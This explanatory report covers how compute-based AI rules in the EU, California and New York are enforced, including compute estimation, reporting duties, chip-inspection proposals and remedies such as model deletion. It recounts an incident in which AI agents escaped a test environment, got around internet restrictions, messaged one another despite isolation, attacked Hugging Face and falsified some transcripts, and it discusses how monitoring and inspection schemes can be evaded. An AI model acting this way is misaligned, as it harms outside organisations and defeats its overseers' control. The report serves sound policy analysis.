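# Enforcing compute-based AI rules: norms, laws and administrative procedures

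## Compute-based rules and what counts as breaking one

Compute-based AI rules are laws, official orders and voluntary commitments that attach duties or limits to an AI system according to how much computation its developer used to train it. The European Union and California have such rules in force, and New York's take effect at the start of 2027. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), a comparison of the laws of California, New York and Illinois, only a few developers and models may currently meet the thresholds. These companies, called frontier developers, train models near the limit of current capability.

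*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) defines enforcement as "a regulator's capacity to prevent or respond to violations of rules". This covers both prevention, such as a chip that cannot run a forbidden job, and response, such as a fine after the job has run. The definition refers to regulators, but newspapers, customers and employees also respond to violations, and theirs may be the only response where no court or agency has power to act. Anyone enforcing a rule must first know what would violate it. This is less obvious than it looks for compute-based rules, because exceeding the compute threshold is usually not an offence.

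### Training compute and how to estimate it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, one arithmetic step on a computer. It measures a total, like the distance a car has travelled, whereas a chip's speed is a number of FLOP per second. For a dense transformer, the kind of language model in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, a short formula gives a good estimate:

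C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes roughly four more. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the same formula, with P in place of N. For designs that use only some of their parameters for each token, N must count only the parameters used.

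Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The training compute is C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold for the most capable models (10^25 FLOP) but below California's (10^26 FLOP). Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both thresholds.

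A developer can also calculate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached in practice. The European Commission assumes that an H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and reaches half of that in practice. At that rate, the trillion-parameter run would take 30,000 chips about 94 days. This method requires only data-centre records, not knowledge of the model's design, and a compute provider (a company that rents out computing power) also has those records.

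Neither method is exact, and the Commission accepts an estimate accurate to within 30 per cent. An error of that size would not change which thresholds the 400-billion-parameter model crosses. The trillion-parameter model's compute, however, could be anywhere from 8.4 × 10^25 to 1.56 × 10^26 FLOP, and the lower end of that range is below California's threshold.

Regulators and researchers also disagree about which computation to count. The European Commission includes pre-training (the long first run on a large body of data), later fine-tuning, and the generation of artificial training data that is not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, all 100 count. Safety testing does not count, nor do failed experiments whose only benefit was what the staff learned. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, would count only pre-training,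 because research on model performance relates it to pre-training compute and because fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent, or 14 per cent in the largest ordinary case they knew. Those percentages are probably out of date, since developers have put far more computation into later training stages since 2024. Heim and Koessler also report that work after pre-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, which is a reason to monitor that work even if it uses few FLOP.

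### Why lawmakers use compute, and what it misses

Compute-based rules are appealing largely because they can apply before a model exists, when nobody can test it. A developer must reserve chips before a large training run, so it knows in advance roughly how much compute the run will use. Heim and Koessler add that compute is easy to calculate and that outsiders can check it without learning how the model works. Using more compute also costs more, so a high threshold does not affect universities and small firms. A developer that cuts its compute to evade the threshold will end up with a weaker model if its methods stay the same.

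Compute is much less closely tied to danger. Research on scaling has found that a model's prediction errors fall fairly smoothly as compute rises, but what the model can then do is harder to foresee. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, describes early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 that scored close to zero on arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The article also reports the objection that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and replies that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter. Whether an ability does harm also depends on who can use the model and under what safeguards, which the FLOP count doesn't measure.

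So a threshold will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. A chess program trained with 10^24 FLOP is harmless, but a small specialised biology model might not be. Thresholds also become less effective as algorithms improve. The same article cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that rate held for three years, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model with one sixteenth of the compute, about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the European threshold.

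For these reasons the article recommends treating a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". The EU's AI Act comes close to this. A model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to be a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, the legal category for the most capable general models. Its provider may argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones, but the provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument, and safeguards are not a valid basis for it. The Commission may also place a model below the threshold in this category based on its capabilities or impact.

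### What the rules demand

| Training compute | Rule | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU guidelines, for models that generate language, images or video | The Commission will normally treat the model as general-purpose; duties of documentation and copyright follow |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk; duties to notify, evaluate and reduce risk |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 | Duties to report incidents; further duties for developers with revenue above $500 million |
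| 10^26 FLOP | US Executive Order 14110 (2023, since revoked) | Duty to report to the federal government |

A company that modifies someone else's model can also come under the EU rules if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the law firm Slaughter and May in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For the 400-billion-parameter model above, the threshold would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

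The least a compute-based rule can require is notification. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first government compute threshold. It required companies to tell the federal government about any model they were training or planning to train with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in 2025. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass 10^25 FLOP, which can be before training starts.

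Other duties concern publication. SB 53 requires a large developer, one with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, to publish and follow a safety framework that sets out how it assesses catastrophic risks and what it does about them. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, points out that the commitments in the framework are legally binding and that a developer that fails to keep them faces a civil penalty. Because the statute lists the topics but leaves the company to write the commitments, a company that commits itself to precise safeguards takes on a stricter legal duty than a competitor that stays vague.

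New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but requires more detailed frameworks. KPMG notes that the Illinois law is the first to require third-party audits. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes a June 2026 discussion draft from two members of Congress, one from each party, that would write the state rules into federal law. The think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, sees an emerging consensus on this kind of duty to publish and implement a safety framework.

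The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, whether or not they have promised to. They must evaluate the model, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. They can show compliance by following a code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have signed, or by some other adequate means.

Permission requirements and compute caps exist only as proposals. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that would start a large training run only after several parties, perhaps a regulator and an independent auditor, had each signed off cryptographically. They compare this to the locks on nuclear weapons that require more than one authorised person. To enforce a cap, they suggest limiting how fast a chip can communicate with chips outside a small authorised group, so that nobody could connect enough chips for a very large run. They call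 such mechanisms highly speculative and unproven.

Every compute threshold in the table attaches duties to a large model or its developer, and none forbids a training run for its size alone. Another jurisdiction may have a flat prohibition, but none is known so far. The size of a run therefore doesn't determine whether the developer has broken a rule. A developer can violate the AI Act with a harmless model by failing to notify the Commission, and can meet every filing requirement while training a worrying one.

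### When a risky system is a violation

The rules take the form of norms, statutes and administrative procedures. A norm is an expectation or public commitment that no court or agency can compel anyone to meet. One example is the agreement on responsible development that major AI companies signed at the White House's invitation, which NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes as nonbinding. A statute is a law passed by a legislature, such as SB 53, and a court or agency imposes its penalties. An administrative procedure is the process a public agency follows to investigate, order changes, grant or withdraw permission, and impose fines. For example, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 29 August 2026 (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). The three forms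 overlap considerably. SB 53 turns a company's own commitment into a statutory duty, and legislatures often write only the high-level rule and leave the details and enforcement to an agency, as a primer on regulation from the course provider AI Safety Fundamentals (2023) explains.

None of these laws creates an offence called "training an excessively risky system". Which rule a developer breaks by training one depends on what it has promised, where it operates and what the authorities have already told it. If it promised to stop at a certain danger level and no statute backs the promise, it has broken only a commitment. Under SB 53 or the AI Act, the same conduct may breach a statutory duty. If an agency has ordered safeguards and the developer continues without them, it breaches the order, and the dispute is then over whether it obeyed rather than how dangerous the model is.

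General law, written without AI in mind, can also apply. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when the company's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office as accusing OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. That is close to an accusation of excessively risky training, but the suit relies on old legal claims. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists them as unfair competition and public nuisance, meaning harm to a community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim depends on a compute threshold. No court has ruled on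 the allegations, and OpenAI told NPR that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. Compute could still be evidence in such a case. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that courts might treat it as one indicator of whether a developer could have foreseen the harm.

A developer could also train a very dangerous system without breaking any rule. The clearest case is a company that is below every threshold, has promised nothing and has harmed nobody. The situation in the EU is less clear. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before it places them on the market, but the European Commission treats a model's life as starting with the large pre-training run and expects providers to assess and reduce systemic risk from then on.

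The July incident made this a practical question. When the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had hacked outside organisations, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from testing. A Commission official said the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, according to the Italian news site Punto Informatico in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Bloomberg's unnamed sources had a somewhat different theory, that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research, as the Greek site Newsit reports in *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*.

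One way to reconcile the official's answer with the guidelines is to read the duties as applying only to a model that reaches the market, by release or by escape, but then covering its whole development. On that reading, the Act does not cover a model that stays in the laboratory, however dangerous it is. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the matter.

### A hypothetical case

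In this hypothetical case, a developer in California, with yearly revenue well above $500 million and customers in the EU, begins the run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP worked out above. In its published safety framework, the company defines a danger level as the ability to break into well-defended computer networks without human help. It promises that if a model reaches this level, it will halt training until it has moved the model to an isolated cluster and set up continuous monitoring. Two thirds of the way through the run, at 8 × 10^25 FLOP, the company's testers find that the model has crossed the level. The managers read the result but let training continue without the isolated cluster or the monitoring. The model does not escape, nobody outside the company is harmed, and the company has not yet released the model.

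The company has clearly broken a public commitment. It has very likely breached SB 53 too, even though it has used less than 10^26 FLOP so far, because the statute covers developers that have begun a training run of that size. The breach is not certain because much depends on the wording of the commitment. If the company had promised only "appropriate safeguards", its lawyers could argue that it had kept its promise. Whether it has breached the AI Act's duty to reduce risk depends on the unsettled question of how the Act treats models still in development. No agency has given the company an order it could disobey, and so far only the testers and managers know about the result. A public nuisance claim looks weak while no one has been harmed, although a state might argue that the company misled the public about its safeguards. If the company had only trained models of the 400-billion-parameter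 size, SB 53 would not cover it, and the broken promise would be a matter for norms and perhaps general law.

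## How a violation is found and proved

In the hypothetical case above, only the company's testers and managers know that the model has crossed the danger level. An enforcer needs evidence of this, which can come from the developer's own reports, its employees, victims, outside investigators, the companies that rent out chips, or the chips themselves. Most of these sources can show how large a training run was or how dangerous the model is, but not both.

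### Reports from the developer

A developer that notifies the European Commission of a large run has admitted the run's size, and nobody needs to prove it. Incident reports concern what went wrong afterwards. Kodama and Chen set out the deadlines:

| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control; a catastrophic risk that comes to pass; unauthorised access to model weights (the trained parameters) that leads to death or injury; a model's deceptive subversion of its developer's controls | 15 days from discovery |
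| California's SB 53 | Any such incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
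| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Californian reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, except for 24-hour notices, which go to whichever authority fits the danger, such as the police. Companies that have signed the EU code report to the AI Office. They must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that, and these reports must include a root cause analysis. An outsider could rarely write such an analysis, so a candid report is very useful to an enforcer.

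The weakness is that the company must first notice the incident and then decide that it fits a category. The hypothetical company has no incident to report in California, because a worrying test result with no harm and no subversion of controls fits none of the four categories. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. The test result might belong in that summary if the company's staff were already using the half-trained model for their own work, but if they were only training it, the company could argue that it did not.

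### Employees

One of the testers could go to the authorities. SB 53 protects California-based staff who assess or manage risk when they report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They may report it to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or a supervisor or colleague with power to act. Older Californian employment law also protects any employee in the state who reports a suspected breach of a statute, and this covers breaches of a company's safety framework because SB 53 makes the framework binding. Both laws protect a tester who turns out to be wrong, as long as the tester had reasonable cause for the belief. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

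Companies that have signed the EU code promise not to retaliate against staff who take information about systemic risk to the authorities. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblowing Directive has given enforceable protection to employees whose contracts fall under EU law. The AI Office accepts reports through an online tool. A tester who works outside California on a contract that doesn't fall under EU law may be protected by neither California law nor the directive.

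Only employees can tell an enforcer what the managers knew and when. But a tester's account is usually a lead rather than proof, so the enforcer would still want the test results and the messages about them. Employees also can't report what they haven't noticed, which mattered in July 2026.

### A victim notices first: the Hugging Face incident

A victim can examine the evidence on its own machines without anyone's permission. On 16 July 2026 the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which announced that the company had detected and responded to an intrusion that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out from start to finish. OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were its own. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

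| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents reaching the internet when they should not |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff decide that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have compromised an internal system and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
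| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A further alert prompts an investigation at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

Hugging Face had already called the FBI by the time OpenAI told it about the hack, according to unnamed sources in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a July Reuters story carried by The Straits Times. According to the story, the companies first communicated about the hack on or around 20 July. That is compatible with OpenAI's report if the enquiry of 17 July was only a customer's question. OpenAI told Reuters that the story contained several inaccuracies but did not name them.

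The date on which OpenAI "knew" therefore depends on what it had to know. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Some staff had by then known for almost two months that agents were getting around restrictions on internet access, although OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of what the agents were doing. OpenAI also concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Those signals matter as evidence because California's attorney general, whose lawsuit the Los Angeles Times describes, claims that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

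The reporting deadline might also depend on which date counts as discovery. A report would be due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack, if the fifteen days ran from the alert of 27 June, and on 4 August if they ran from 20 July. SB 53 probably did not require a report in June, since no outsider had yet suffered harm and the nearest category is a model's deceptive subversion of its developer's controls, which does not cover every case of getting past a restriction. Still, a deadline that runs from discovery gives a company little reason to investigate an ambiguous alert closely.

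The European duty has a different gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies once a model is on the market, and that the model behind most of the attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never released. If an escape can bring a model under the rules, as the Commission official believes, the duty would still apply to that model. The duty might also apply through GPT-5.6 Sol, a second model that took part in the attack, if OpenAI had already placed it on the EU market.

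Many violations have no victim who could report them, such as when a company fails to notify the Commission or trains past its own danger level without an accident. Hugging Face was also an unusually capable victim, an AI company that used its own AI tools to analyse the attack.

### What outside investigators can add

OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), their 91-page analysis came out the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

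The investigators also corrected the record on the agents' motive, which an enforcer with only OpenAI's account would have got wrong. Fifteen state attorneys general had told OpenAI in a letter on 3 August that the intrusion was meant to steal an answer key for the test (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). OpenAI's report likewise describes the agents as looking for solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

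The outside analysis added almost nothing about what OpenAI's staff saw in May and June and what they did about it, which is the question that matters most for liability. OpenAI limited the analysis to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. In a post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, lists what the agreement left out: how well the safeguards worked, how far the compromise went, and whether OpenAI had investigated properly. The evidence about May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

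METR discloses other limits on its investigation. The team had six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public, though METR says it knows of no important redaction that the analysis omits. There were about 1,300 very long transcripts, so the team left much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The agents under study had made small-scale falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced its drafting, although it stands by its conclusions.

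Invited investigators depend on their host's goodwill, and METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review such inquiries. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has counted 44 incidents in which large developers' agents escaped from a test, fabricated results or did something their users had not wanted. International Business Times UK reports that California's complaint cites OpenAI's own count of more than 80 times it lost control of agents during testing. The two counts use different definitions, but they suggest that the public record is far from complete. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that Anthropic and Meta disclosed hacks by their own models in the weeks after the attack.

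Public authorities can demand information that METR had to request. The fifteen attorneys general took their facts from news reports, but they asked OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident, of earlier intrusions and of staff concerns about safeguards. They warned that a court could impose sanctions if evidence disappeared, and demanded that OpenAI not punish whistleblowers. Alabama's attorney general later issued a subpoena, and California's did the same in October. The Commission also has the power to request information.

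The EU code requires signatories to have independent evaluators test each new model unless it counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. The code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release, and they may receive a version of the model with minimal safeguards. These tests provide good evidence of what a model can do, but they come late for the hypothetical company, whose model is two thirds of the way through training and has no release date.

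### Records of computing power

A compute provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long. An enforcer could use this information and the hardware method described earlier to estimate the compute of the 30,000-chip run without the developer's help.

That estimate is how much computation the chips could have done at the assumed efficiency, but the customer might have used them part of the time to answer users' questions or for work unrelated to AI. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for monitoring large training runs, Shavit (2023) finds no straightforward way to tell from a chip's activity whether it is training a model or doing something else, such as running a climate simulation. Beneficial and criminal training runs also look the same from outside, because they use the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Billing records can therefore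 support or contradict a developer's compute figure, but they reveal almost nothing about whether a training run is dangerous. If a developer owns its data centres, there is no outside provider to ask. Where there is one, an enforcer would generally need a legal demand or the provider's cooperation to see the records, because the duties in the EU, California and New York fall on developers.

### Inspecting the chips

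Shavit's four-part proposal would replace trust in anyone's records with physical checks. He designed it for governments overseeing companies and for countries overseeing one another, so it has to work against a developer that will cheat if it can still appear compliant.

First, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses work at random moments and copies the model weights then in memory. The timing must be random, or the owner could swap in false weights just before each copy. The owner keeps this snapshot. The chip, or a server the inspectors trust, keeps only a hash, a short code calculated from the snapshot that in practice no other data would produce. An inspector can later ask for the snapshot and check it against the hash.

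Inspectors cannot interpret a snapshot of the weights on its own, so the developer must also keep a training transcript. This contains the training data in order, the settings, and full copies of the weights saved at intervals. Together they almost completely determine what the weights should have been at any moment. To check a transcript, inspectors pick a few intervals, repeat the training from one saved copy to the next, and see whether the result matches the later copy within a small margin, since hardware noise prevents an exact match. They do this on an isolated group of computers that both sides trust, so that the developer's data does not leak.

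Inspectors then examine a random sample of chips, either in the data centre or at a neutral site. They confirm each serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. Remote reporting would be cheaper, but an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections, and most such attacks leave damage that an inspector could see.

Random sampling works only if the inspectors know about every chip. The last part of the scheme is therefore a directory that records who owns each chip, from the factory through every sale. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient training, so recording chips at the factory is manageable. If chips go missing, the last recorded holder is responsible.

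### How many inspections are enough

Suppose that a share f of the chips took part in a forbidden run and that inspectors choose n chips at random. Each choice misses the run with probability 1 − f, so the chance of finding at least one chip that took part is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 per cent of the chips took part, f is 0.01, and 299 inspections give 1 − 0.99^299 ≈ 0.95, a 95 per cent chance. The number of inspections needed depends on the share of chips that took part, not on how many did. The 30,000-chip run would be 1 per cent of a stock of 3 million chips. In a stock of 300,000 it would be 10 per cent, and 29 inspections would be enough for the same chance. In a stock of 30 million, almost 3,000 would be needed.

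The simple rule assumes that every chip in the run holds a snapshot, but Shavit's full version allows for chips that do not. If a chip saves a snapshot once every ten days on average, the chance that it has at least one after 30 days is 1 − e^(−3), or 95 per cent, so the number of inspections needed rises from 299 to 314. A more important correction is for snapshots saved before the run passed the legal limit. These do not prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped before passing it. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the limit, though inspectors can compensate by setting their own target at half the legal limit.

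He calculates that inspectors would need to make 771 inspections a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP among 100,000 H100 chips within 30 days of its end. A run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP requires only 60, because it occupies more of the chips. A run spread across several owners is harder to find unless inspectors treat all the owners' chips as one stock. For a worldwide stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, detecting a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors; the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. These estimates rest on assumptions from 2023, and the number of inspections grows in proportion to the stock.

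As of late 2026 there is no publicly known government programme of this kind, and none of the rules in the EU, California or New York requires one, so enforcers have to work with documents and witnesses. Some components existed when Shavit wrote. Certain chips had suitable security features, NVIDIA had used signed firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its processors, and export controls gave governments a reason to track sales. But Shavit left the central component, a secure method of checking transcripts, as an open problem, and researchers had found ways to fake the existing kind of training record. Hundreds of thousands of chips without the necessary features were also already in use. Because nobody can reliably separate AI training from other heavy computing, some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only chips whose owners had agreed to let inspectors monitor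 them.

### Proving the amount of compute and proving the risk

Training compute can be calculated from good records, but the result depends on what is counted, and there is some disagreement about that. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 2 × 10^24 for later stages. The Commission's method counts both, giving a total of 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold. Heim and Koessler prefer to count only pre-training, which would put the same model below the threshold.

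Total training compute is also harder to verify when a company reuses an existing model. If a company takes the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example and trains it further with 10^25 FLOP, its own records will cover only that amount, although the total is 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the EU guidelines, this modification does not bring the company under the rules as a provider, because it uses less than one third of the original compute, but an enforcer needs the original developer's figure to establish this. Shavit's scheme would require every run to start from random weights generated in a known way, so that inspectors can see where training began. A run that starts from an already trained model does not meet this condition, so inspectors would need the transcripts of both runs.

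None of this establishes that a model is too dangerous. Establishing that requires evaluating what the model can do and then judging whether the safeguards were adequate. Shavit's inspectors could run agreed tests on the weights, but test results depend heavily on the set-up. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would attack computer infrastructure during cybersecurity tests. It found that the instructions and surrounding software of the ordinary ChatGPT product could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. No outsider has confirmed the figure. If it is right, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer could present very different risks for the same weights and training compute. The laboratory set-up is surely the relevant one for an accident in a laboratory, but a company will want to cite results from its product's set-up.

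The rule determines how much of this an enforcer must prove. Under SB 53, three pieces of evidence might be enough against the hypothetical company: the published promise, the test result, and records showing that it kept training without the isolated cluster or the monitoring. The company could still dispute whether the test showed an ability to break into "well-defended" networks "without human help", but the enforcer would not have to prove that a catastrophe was likely. Under the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risk, or in a public nuisance suit, the enforcer would have to argue that the risk itself was too high, and the developer would have most of the evidence and experts.

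## What can be done about a violation, and how large a penalty must be

If an enforcer can prove its case against the hypothetical company, it must then choose a remedy, meaning what it will order the company to do or suffer. It could act on the training run, the model, the company or the managers, but acting on one may do nothing about the others. For example, if it only pauses the run, the company still has weights that have already crossed the danger level.

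### Remedies for the run, the model, the firm and individuals

An enforcer can pause a training run, let it continue under conditions or end it for good. A pause is much milder than termination because the developer can save the weights and resume from the same point. For the hypothetical company, the obvious conditions for continuing are the isolated cluster and continuous monitoring it promised. California is similarly suing to make OpenAI set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The usual legal instrument is an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something.

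Remedies for the model include securing its weights against theft, restricting its use, withdrawing it from the market and deleting it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a range of outcomes for a risk assessment, from unrestricted release to no release. One option in between is to release the model after further training makes it less likely to follow risky instructions. An enforcer could choose from the same range, but blocking release would not remove all the danger, because hackers could still steal and run the model, and the developer's own staff could use it dangerously (AI Safety Fundamentals).

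Remedies against the firm include fines, surrender of profits, supervision and loss of permission. California is asking a judge to make OpenAI give up any profits from practices the state calls risky, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Surrender of profits would achieve little against the hypothetical company, which has earned nothing from its unfinished model. Supervision could mean regular reports to an agency or an outside monitor inside the company. Permission can be withdrawn only if a rule requires it in the first place, and no compute-based rule yet does. Anderljung and colleagues suggest requiring licences to release frontier models and perhaps to develop them. Sastry and colleagues mention reducing a violator's access to computing power instead, which needs no licence.

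Individuals can face fines, bans or prosecution. In March 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, announced a settlement with Air AI, which it had accused of deceiving small businesses about likely earnings. The settlement bans both the company and its operators from selling business opportunities (the National Law Review's *Company Banned from Marketing Business Opportunities to Settle FTC Charges* (2026)). According to International Business Times UK, California's complaint against OpenAI so far names two organisations and no individuals, but leaves room for 100 unidentified defendants. Personal liability can matter even when the company's fine is large, because a manager whose pay depends on an early release may not mind a fine that shareholders bear.

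| Target | Remedies | Effect once outsiders have the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Pause, conditions, termination | Can prevent a more capable version, but does nothing about existing copies |
| Model | Secure the weights, restrict use, withdraw, delete | Reaches the developer's own copies and services, and other copies only if an enforcer can find their holders |
| Firm | Fine, surrender of profits, supervision, loss of permission | Still punishes the firm and can improve its future conduct |
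| Individuals | Fine, ban, prosecution | Still punishes those responsible |

Once outsiders have a model's weights, most of the responses that still work are punishments. Running a model for one user takes far less computing power than training it, and people can compress a model to run on more kinds of hardware, according to Sastry and colleagues. An enforcer therefore can't expect every holder of a copy to need a large data centre. Sastry and colleagues add that cheap further training can make a model less safe.

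Theft by a single group is easier to deal with than publication, because the police may be able to find the group before it passes the weights on. Even after the weights are published, compute providers could help with individual cases. Sastry and colleagues suggest that if investigators can trace harmful outputs to a particular model, a provider could shut down the system producing them and help identify who deployed it. They compare this to shutting down the servers behind an anonymous website that sells illegal drugs. But this stops only one system at a time, and it doesn't work against anyone running the model on their own hardware. For the hypothetical company, securing the weights is therefore more urgent than deciding on a fine.

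### Orders to delete a model

The FTC has ordered several companies to destroy models, as the legal scholar Margot Kaminski describes in a 2025 review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. The first order, in 2019, required Cambridge Analytica to delete any algorithms derived even partly from the consumer data at issue. By 2024 the FTC had issued similar orders against Everalbum, Weight Watchers, Ring, Edmodo, Rite Aid and Avast.

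Everalbum ran a photo storage app. In announcing a settlement with the company, the FTC alleged that Everalbum had used millions of facial images from users' photos to develop facial recognition technology, and had broken a promise to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos, the facial data of users who had not given express consent, and any facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. An article on JD Supra, a legal commentary site, called the deletion of models an "exceptional step". The announced terms included no fine, but each later violation of the order could cost up to $43,280.

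Everalbum had ninety days to delete the models, and in January 2022 it reported to the FTC that it had done so. The law firm Mintz (2024) cites this report as proof that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms. The report is reasonable evidence, but it is the company's own statement and would be hard to check, because a copy of a model is only a file.

Deletion can be combined with a fine. Weight Watchers and its subsidiary Kurbo agreed to pay $1.5 million and delete the personal information they had collected from children and any models developed with improperly obtained data. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) warned that deletion might become a standard penalty even where models were not the real issue.

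These orders show that an American agency can get a company to agree to destroy a model, but they are a weak precedent for destroying a frontier model on the grounds that it is dangerous. All the orders that Mintz describes came from settlements, and Kaminski notes that deletion has hardly been litigated. Their legal basis is also open to argument, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the FTC could not use its power to seek injunctions to make companies hand over past profits. According to Kaminski, *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) argues that deletion may still be lawful because it governs a company's future conduct and involves no payment.

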